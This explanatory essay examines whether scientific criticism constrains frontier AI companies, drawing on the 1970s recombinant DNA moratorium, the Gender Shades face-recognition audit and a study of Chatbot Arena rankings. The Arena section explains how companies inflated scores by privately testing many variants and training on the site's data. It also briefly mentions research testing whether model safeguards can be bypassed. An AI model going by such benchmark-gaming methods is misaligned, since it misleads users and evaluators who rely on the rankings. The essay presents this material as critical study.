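# Whether scientific consensus and academic feedback can constrain frontier AI development

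## How scientific criticism could restrain a company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. They train each model on enormous amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips, and then sell access to it, usually as a chatbot or as software that carries out tasks for users. Scientists outside these companies, and some inside them, criticise the models by publishing tests, signing open letters, sitting on expert panels and advising governments. It is harder to establish whether this criticism changes what a company does, because the company must also satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

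For most of its history, AI research took place mainly in universities. Companies began hiring leading researchers in large numbers in the early 2010s, after neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) proved good at recognising images and speech. In 2013 Google bought a small company that Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had formed with two students, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit and later became a company. Belfield (2020) observed in *Activism by the AI Community* that by the end of the decade almost everyone in the field was an employee, most of them in fairly large corporate or academic laboratories.

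Company and university researchers still publish in much the same places. Independent experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, a process known as peer review. Review takes months, so AI researchers commonly post a paper online first as a preprint, and others read and cite it before any reviews are in. A company can therefore dismiss a damaging preprint as unreviewed, and by the time the review is finished, the company may have replaced the model the paper criticizes.

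Scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among a field's experts built on accumulated evidence, takes far longer. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are informative, because science is similarly strict about which evidence counts. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and something like a consensus emerged about eighty years later. AI is changing too fast for that timetable. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on, fearing they would be assigned to work without AI. Planned Obsolescence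 still suggests that a consensus could form in time to support technical standards, since rapid progress also produces evidence rapidly, but there is little to support that hope so far.

### Merton's norms and company secrets

People who criticise a company on scientific grounds usually have some picture of how science ought to work. The sociologist Robert Merton gave that picture its classic form in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which describes four norms that scientists regard as binding on one another. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by the same impersonal criteria whoever makes it. Disinterestedness means that the institution of science holds its members to honest work whatever their private motives. "Communism" means common ownership of results, so a discoverer earns recognition but has no right to keep the discovery secret. Organised scepticism means withholding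 judgement until the evidence and the logic have stood up to scrutiny. It depends on shared results, because colleagues cannot check work they cannot see. Merton found no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people, and thought fraud was rare in science because colleagues could verify each other's work.

Merton also saw that business runs on a different principle. He wrote that common ownership of knowledge is incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he quoted an 1897 American court decision that allowed an inventor to withhold an invention from the public altogether. A frontier AI company operates partly like a scientific institution and partly like a business. Its researchers publish papers and attend academic conferences, while the company commonly withholds its training data, many details of its methods and often the model itself. Outsiders can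 test the product, but they cannot repeat the work that produced it. This is not improper for a business, but it means that the discipline Merton relied on, exposure by colleagues who can check the work, only partly constrains such a company, and critics need another way to constrain it.

### What counts as a constraint

Scientific criticism counts as a constraint here if it causes a company to change what it trains, releases or publishes. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the criticism.

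Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees protested. Its involvement became public in March 2018. According to Belfield, 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the project in April. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. This timing fits well with the idea that employee pressure constrained the company. But the protest also drew public attention, and Google, which has many ordinary users, might have withdrawn to protect its reputation even if it had not feared losing staff. Both motives may have played a part, since companies usually act for several reasons at once. They seldom say which critic influenced them, perhaps because doing so would encourage further demands.

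The evidence therefore has to be indirect. It is fairly strong when a company changes what its critics complained about, soon after they complained, and gives something up to do so. It is stronger if uncriticised competitors in the same market carried on as before. Testimony or documents from inside the company are better still. A new statement of principles proves little, since a company can publish one without giving anything up. Judging each case requires knowing what the scientists asked for, what power they had over the company, what the company then did, and what else could explain its response.

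### Four routes from criticism to decision

Scientific criticism can restrain a company only if someone whose cooperation the company needs acts on it, or if the company at least expects them to.

Reputational pressure depends on customers and investors taking a finding seriously enough to spend or invest their money elsewhere. Belfield argued that Google, which needs the public to use its services, is more exposed to consumer opinion than Palantir, a data-analysis company with fewer, larger clients. Frontier AI companies sell to both kinds of buyer. But even a worried customer has little reason to leave unless a competitor's product is better on the point at issue, so a critic who compares named companies has an advantage over one who criticizes a single company.

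A company also needs the goodwill of its research staff, who can refuse work or resign. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that AI researchers could "vote with their feet" because they were scarce. The threat works only while replacements are hard to find, a condition central to theories of workers' bargaining power. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Non-disclosure agreements weaken the effect of resignations because they can stop people from explaining publicly why they left.

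Scientists elsewhere can also withhold their cooperation. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre that they believed was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott was easy to organise, but a university can hardly function without academic partners, whereas a rich company can hire its own experts. Such a company needs outsiders mainly for tests that buyers and governments will believe and for the training of its future employees.

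The remaining route is through the state, and it requires legislators, regulators or funding bodies to turn scientific advice into law or a condition of funding. Networks of experts with a common policy aim, which political scientists call epistemic communities, have often tried to make this happen. The European Commission, for example, appointed a group of 52 experts on AI, and Commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that their recommendations would form the basis of EU regulation. Some of the experts came from industry, so companies also helped draft the advice. This route tends to be slow, but a company cannot simply decline to take part.

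### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists who believe in restraint often point to a precedent from biology, the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) called the meeting "near-mythic" and wrote that its legacy lies more in the idea that scientists can govern themselves than in any rule it produced. AI researchers met there in January 2017 to draw up a list of principles, which several thousand of them signed.

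Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have spliced together from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert foreign genes into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and to grow the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The first person to stop was Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts how she told a summer course in 1971 that she planned to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The course's teacher, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment end. Mertz dropped it, and that winter Berg suspended the whole line of work, although no rule required either of them to stop.

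Others pressed on. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, grew spliced plasmids in bacteria, and alarmed colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

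- building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

They also called for an international meeting and for a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research, to write guidelines. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

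Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The moratorium was modest in some respects, since it covered two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. Cohen and Boyer, who were as well placed as anyone to break it, had both signed the request for it. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume with safety barriers matched to its estimated risk.

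On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (1976) issued guidelines stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines as director of the NIH, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the voluntary Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists".

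A condition of funding replaced them. The guidelines bound the NIH's own laboratories and the scientists who held its grants and contracts. The Office of Technology Assessment (1981), an agency that advised Congress, explained in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* that the NIH could suspend or end its support for the offending project, or for every project at the institution. Research with other funders also had to comply if the institution took NIH money for recombinant DNA work. The NIH paid for the vast majority of such projects, so academic biologists had a lot to lose. Frontier AI companies are funded by investment and sales, so no funding agency has comparable power over them.

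Even this power did not prevent every breach. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the team learned of the mistake but kept working with the resulting bacteria, and destroyed them only later.

Private firms did not have to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Congress considered a dozen bills on the research in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have covered industry, but passed none of them. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that most firms complied anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons, none of which was the scientists' example. A firm that ignored the guidelines risked losing a negligence suit, because a court would probably treat them as the standard of proper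 care. Firms also wanted to avoid a statute. And for drug companies, the rules on large-scale production resembled precautions they already took against contaminated products. Officials saw faster patent processing as a further inducement. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government explanation of the scheme, acknowledged that no statute let the government impose the guidelines on privately funded institutions, but noted that it could require a certificate of compliance from applicants for faster processing.

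The best evidence that the controversy changed a company's conduct concerns Genentech, which Boyer founded with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory at the highest level of containment. Boyer did not want to work in one, so Genentech arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene, to which the guidelines did not apply. Arthur Riggs, one of the scientists it hired, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Participants rarely say this so plainly. The controversy changed Genentech's method, but the company and its partners still made insulin in bacteria in September 1978, using the artificial gene, ahead of competitors who had set out to clone the natural one.

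The American guidelines prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus for a time, which gave two European groups a head start of about a year. But the guidelines became less burdensome as researchers gained experience and most concluded that the early fears had been exaggerated. By 1981 they could do about 85% of the permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment. Firms therefore never had to show whether they would obey a burdensome voluntary rule for long. The Office of Technology Assessment had particular doubts about newcomers, which had not lived through the years when legislation seemed inevitable and might be inclined to take shortcuts because they had entered the race late.

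## What universities depend on AI companies for

The NIH could make academic biologists follow its rules because it paid for their research. University researchers who criticise frontier AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, because the companies supply much of what AI research now needs, including money and models, and hire most of the people universities train. A critic who depends on a company in one of these ways may be unable to check its claims, or may have something to lose by trying. This matters much more for some kinds of criticism than for others.

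### Computing power

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than a university can normally afford. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute HAI, counted 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87, or 91.6%. Companies and universities built another five together, and universities built only one alone. The count relies on a list from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. It omits many small models that universities train, so the 91.6% is best read as industry's share of notable models rather than of all models.

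The models that university groups can train have become hard to compare with those that frontier companies train. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI. The shortage of computing power at universities is easier to see. On Canada's national research computing platform, academic demand for graphics processing units, the chips most often used in AI, grew 25-fold in the decade to 2023, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it.

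Small models can still perform well. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from the company xAI. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers carefully selected and cleaned the training data. A shortage of computing power therefore hinders original research less than it hinders checking what a company has done with a much larger model.

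Critics need large computers mainly when they dispute how training produced a behaviour. Suppose a company reports that a new training method makes its largest model less likely to deceive users. To test this properly, an outsider would have to train the same model with and without the method and compare the results. A university group could run the experiment on a small model. But some abilities and faults appear only in large models, so the company could reasonably answer that the result does not carry over. The group would also need the company's training code. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with open-source code.

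Much other criticism needs far less. A researcher can find out whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, or treats one group of users worse than another, mainly by questioning it many times and judging the answers. Research on how AI affects its users needs human participants. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them academics, and interviewed 17. The main obstacles to the researchers' work with human subjects were a lack of time, funding and access to participants, which more computing power would not fix. The technical researchers in the survey also tended to value such work less than their colleagues did, so academics' own preferences probably partly explain why there isn't more of it. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one conference, so the field as a whole may differ.

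In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026), both of the National University of Singapore, argue that universities should accept that they cannot compete at the frontier. They think universities should instead judge the quality of research, track where knowledge comes from and whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. They also acknowledge that universities find it increasingly hard to question or reproduce proprietary models. Universities would save money by not competing, but they would still need a way to inspect the companies' models.

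### Staff

According to a widely repeated statistic, almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* traces the series to the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks university computing departments about their graduates. The percentages cover only graduates who specialised in AI and found work in industry, academia or government. Response rates have ranged from 61% to 83% since 2004, so small year-to-year changes mean little.

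The statistic is also out of date. Stanford HAI gives later counts from the same survey:

| Year | To industry | To academia | All, including government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

Companies hired slightly more of these graduates in 2024 than in 2022, but industry's share fell because universities hired nearly twice as many. Stanford HAI sees the fall as a challenge to the idea that experts are leaving academia, but the survey records only the first job after a doctorate, so it misses professors who leave later. In computing as a whole, industry's share has already risen again. The Computing Research Association followed 63 departments and schools from 2020 to 2025. Among their American graduates whose jobs were known, industry's share fell from 63.1%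 in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025.

For people further into their careers, the best evidence comes from a study that linked the publication records of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau data on their jobs and earnings. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of the study by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that 68% of them worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Over the period, earnings in 2015 dollars rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for the top 1% in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 at the top of academia. Researchers who moved permanently to industry then published 65% fewer papers a year and took out 530% more patents. People who might have checked AI companies' claims in public now mostly work on the companies' products, though nobody knows how many of the missing papers would have criticised an AI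 company, and perhaps few would have.

Higher pay is only part of what draws researchers to AI companies. Rowan Zellers had been happy at the University of Washington and had once thought most big industry laboratories were a poor fit. Zellers explains in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that large-scale basic research had become hard to do in a university and was getting harder. Universities therefore also lose staff because they are short of computing power.

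Some academics have turned the companies down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026), of the University of Texas and Stanford, warn that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. They describe friends and colleagues leaving for what they call the "Silicon Tower", where researchers use models months before the public can. Besides forgoing the salary, academics who stay outside the companies therefore have to study older models, though they remain free to criticize.

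*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues against universities trying to match the companies' offers, partly because pay within academia is already increasingly unequal. It also suggests that the money might come from the same billionaires who back the large technology companies. In that case, universities would keep their staff by becoming more dependent on the industry's money.

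Companies' hiring may also affect researchers who are still at universities. A doctoral student who hopes to work at OpenAI has some reason not to embarrass the company. This effect is difficult to measure because there is no record of the papers people decide not to write. The demand for researchers also gives them some power over a company, as Belfield argued, but only once they work there.

### Money

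Public funding for AI is small compared with what AI companies spend. In 2021 the US government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, about as much as Google's parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Academics who want to do expensive research therefore have good reason to seek grants from companies, and some also work for them part-time. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that AI academics began to earn a growing share of their income from second jobs after 2017, though not all of these jobs are with AI companies.

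Critics often compare these ties with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) made this comparison and warned that company money could make research less impartial and influence the questions that academics ask. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how funding can shift the balance of opinion in a field even if no scientist changes their mind or falsifies a result. Scientists differ in their opinions and methods before any company approaches them. If a company funds those whose work happens to suit it, without interfering in that work, they publish more and advance faster than their colleagues, and their views become more common in the field.

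There is evidence of this sort of bias in other industries. Scientists funded by the tobacco industry were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and researchers funded by soft-drink companies were more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. Companies can also fund sound research that draws attention away from their products. Tobacco companies, for example, promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see something similar in research on online misinformation, where Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of how to nudge users into better behaviour. Such studies may be useful, but they don't address the design of the platforms.

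The comparison with tobacco companies may apply only partly to frontier AI. Most of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' evidence about technology companies concerns social media, particularly Meta. Tobacco companies wanted people to believe that cigarettes were safe, whereas frontier AI companies publish warnings about their own products. Company money could still bias the field, but it is more likely to favour research on some dangers over others.

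The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members do not take money from large technology companies, reports in *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) that funders with close connections to Silicon Valley increasingly dominate the field. It says these funders prefer to support research on distant, speculative threats over research on present harms such as manipulation and biased decisions. The Coalition is asking for more money for the kind of work its members do, so it is not a neutral observer. It also blames the US government for cutting grants and for scaring charitable foundations away from subjects such as disinformation. If it is right, academics are becoming more dependent on the industry partly because other funders are withdrawing.

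Records of how millions of people use a chatbot belong to the company that runs it, so researchers need the company's permission to study them. Epidemiologists who studied tobacco were better off in this respect, because they could find smokers and follow their health without asking a cigarette company.

### Which risks companies and universities study

If commercial incentives influence research, companies and universities should study different things. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using 9,439 papers about generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from o3-mini, a model made by OpenAI, one of the companies they were studying, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted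 them into eight categories.

The universities published 795 of the safety and reliability papers and the companies published 383, but safety made up a larger share of the companies' output because the universities published far more papers overall. Within safety research, the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and on testing before release. They worked less on bias in models, until only academics were studying it much.

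Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once a product is in use. These included persuasion, misinformation, use in medicine and finance, and business liabilities such as copyright violations, coding errors and invented facts. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with these risks. Strauss and colleagues attribute this largely to incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise findings that might put off customers or attract regulators.

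But the universities' figure was not much better, at 6%, and universities do not sell chatbots, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues offer another, that academics cannot get the data they would need to study products in use. Academics may also choose topics on which the companies have already published, because other researchers are already interested in those topics.

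Citation counts give some support to this last suggestion. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By that measure, the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers had 119,845 citations, or about 78 each, and the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858, or about 22 each. Researchers often cite a company's paper simply because they used the model it describes, so the difference suggests that academics frequently start from something a company has made, but it does not mean that company research is better.

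### Access to models

An AI company can see its users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust its model's behaviour and the results of internal tests. Ordinary researchers usually see only the finished product. In 2025 companies most often released models through an API, which lets a customer's program send requests to a model on the company's computers and receive answers. With this access, researchers can show that a model fails at something, but they can rarely show why or how often the failure happens to real users.

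Researchers who test a model in this way are customers and must accept the company's terms of service. If the terms forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, researchers who publish evidence that the safeguards fail also reveal that they broke the terms. A 2024 proposal for a legal safe harbour was meant to shield such researchers from legal consequences as long as they kept to certain conditions. This would make testing less risky, but it would not give researchers access to the company's records. Strauss and colleagues think that wider access will probably require safe harbours too, because a company that discloses its records may expose itself to lawsuits.

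In the Coalition's survey of its members, published in October 2026, 72% of the independent AI researchers who answered said developers' lack of transparency was a major barrier to their work. Of all the researchers surveyed, 55% said their personal safety was getting worse. The Coalition also reports that large AI companies have served aggressive subpoenas on small non-profit organisations. People who join a group that campaigns for access have probably had more trouble with access than most, so the percentages are weak evidence about academics in general, but better evidence that the problem is serious for the people who most want to criticise the companies. A few selected evaluators have much more access to the models than these researchers do.

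Academics can still do a great deal without a company's help, because many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Stanford HAI found that open weights with no restrictions on use were the second most common form of release in 2025. Researchers can look inside such a model or train it further to see whether its safeguards survive, and the developer cannot take back the copies they have downloaded. An API gives much less access. Open models are less helpful for studying closed ones, since a fault in one company's open model does not prove that another company's product has it.

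Working with a company can give academics data they could not get any other way. Joint studies with Meta, for example, examined the effects of its platforms on the 2020 US election. In one, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, people who stopped using a Meta platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. If the platform had no effect, a result at least that strong would occur about 1.5% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. But the researchers were testing many outcomes, which makes some chance findings likely, so they applied a correction. This raised the figure to 7.6%, and they did not treat the result as significant.

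The correction was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta used looser standards in its research on the benefits of its platforms, with a limit of 10% in one study of well-being. They argue that, by those standards, the same result would have shown that the platform changed how people voted. The collaboration still added to public knowledge, because outsiders would have had no result to argue about if Meta had not taken part. Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships with AI companies typically offer very restricted access, and that the company has to approve what its partners publish.

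## Two public audits: face recognition in 2018 and chatbot rankings in 2025

In a public audit, outsiders test a company's product and publish the results, naming the company. An audit works through reputational pressure, and its effects are unusually easy to measure because the auditors can repeat the same test later.

### Gender Shades

By 2017 several companies sold access, through an API, to software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed in *Gender Shades* that two of the usual sets of test photographs were a poor guide to how well this software worked. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the faces in IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% of those in Adience, a set made for testing this kind of software. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so software that got every one of them wrong could still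 have scored more than 95%.

Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research and later dismissed by Google, therefore built their own set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the six populations tend to have either dark or light skin. Three people labelled the faces by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

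In April and May 2017 they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share. They added Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work best on people from the part of the world where their developers are. Google had no comparable product on public offer. The companies' software mislabelled these shares of each group:

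| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people in the set but accounted for more than 60% of each company's errors. A company could still have called its product about 90% accurate by quoting the last column.

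To check whether better photographs from the European parliaments explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were good and the parliament has both lighter and darker members. The pattern was the same, and every mistake Microsoft's software made on the South African faces was on a darker-skinned woman. The researchers were more careful about blaming skin colour itself, because darker skin may go together with facial features, or with ways of looking masculine or feminine, that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

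Buolamwini and Gebru wanted the companies to close these gaps and to report accuracy for each group separately. They had no more access than any customer and no authority over the companies. They notified the companies before publishing, much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three the paper with the companies' names removed. The named results came out in February 2018, and the *New York Times* covered them.

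### The retest

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems on the same faces in August 2018. They also tested systems from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
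| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named before) | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named before) | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions. IBM took 66 days from the date it received the paper, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

The fall in errors proves little by itself, because image recognition was improving throughout the industry. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, makes the study persuasive. General progress should have helped them too, yet in 2018 Amazon, with ample money and engineers, had about the same error rate for darker-skinned women as IBM and Face++ had a year earlier. The named companies also improved most on the group that the audit had singled out. They could not simply have trained on the test photographs,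 because the auditors had not yet released the set, although a determined company could have rebuilt it from parliamentary websites. Both IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions.

The main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The auditors also did not choose at random which companies to name. Kairos's chief executive had discussed *Gender Shades* in public, yet the company still did badly. This suggests that being named matters more than knowing about the problem, though a small firm may have needed longer. On balance, the audit very probably caused much of the improvement, and few claims about scientific criticism of technology companies have evidence this good.

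But the improvement was narrower than it looked. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, examined 189 algorithms, most of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM also assembled a more varied set of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, without the consent of the people in them.

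The companies gave up very little. The repair took months of engineering but lost them no business, and it made their software more accurate overall, which customers want anyway. *Gender Shades* therefore constrained the companies without making them choose between profit and accuracy for darker-skinned women.

### Sales to the police

Other people used the audits as evidence when asking companies to stop selling face recognition, a request Buolamwini and Gebru had not made themselves. A group of Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* in a letter asking the company to stop selling its product to police forces. In spring 2019 dozens of AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, made the same request in an open letter, which also defended Raji and Buolamwini's paper against public attacks by Amazon executives. Amazon continued to sell the product to police after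 both letters.

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM announced that it was leaving the market for general-purpose face recognition. On 10 June Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and on 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it.

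The protests explain the timing far better than the audits do. Amazon had known its audit results for well over a year and had refused the scientists' request when refusing did it little harm. The audits probably help explain why the companies chose this concession. The protesters' demands were about policing in general, so a company that wanted to respond had to find something of its own to change, and two years of published error rates had made face recognition an obvious candidate. Cost may have mattered too, as Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments anyway.

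The three decisions turned out differently. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. In 2022 Microsoft went beyond its promise and began withdrawing the feature that labelled faces as male or female, which *Gender Shades* had tested. IBM, which had made the most sweeping announcement, signed a contract worth about £55 million with the British government in 2023 for a biometrics system that included face matching. It maintained that this was consistent with its 2020 announcement. Meanwhile, police forces could buy face recognition from specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, which had made no similar promises.

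### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer, unlike the task of labeling a photograph of a member of parliament. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, therefore asks users to judge. A visitor types in a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, turns millions of these votes into a ranking that journalists and AI companies often quote.

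It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. The method gives each AI model *i* a positive number π<sub>i</sub> for its strength, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>).

If one model is three times as strong as another, it should win three-quarters of their contests. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and the site publishes them on a logarithmic scale, like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Two models can be compared without a direct contest, through their results against common opponents. But the method assumes that the votes behind each score are an unbiased sample.

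A company can break that assumption by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. Suppose it has 27 variants, each with a true score of 1,200. Each collects enough votes to give its measured score a standard error of 10 points, so about 95% of measurements will fall between 1,180 and 1,220. If the company tests one variant, its score will on average be 1,200. If it tests two and keeps the higher score, the average is about 1,206. With 10 variants the average is about 1,215, and with all 27 it is about 1,220, a gain of 20 points with no improvement in the model.

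Real variants differ in quality, so the company will also tend to pick one that voters like better. This part of the gain is not due to luck, so it remains as more votes come in. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether the voters' preferences match what other users need.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find private variants, they collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Meta had 27 private variants on the site leading up to the release of Llama 4, and another 16 in a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10, and the small company Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

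The researchers also tried the trick themselves in March 2025, entering two identical copies of a small model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

A second complaint was that every contest gives companies data on what real users ask, and Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of it. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% and 70% of the data came from the site. On 500 questions from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against the same opponent. The two copies trained on the site's data did slightly worse than the other on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A company could therefore climb the ranking by learning what the site's users ask and like.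 The researchers also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes in the ranking. The other five came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers acknowledged that they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors' models. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the findings, but most of the findings come from contests and votes that others can count.

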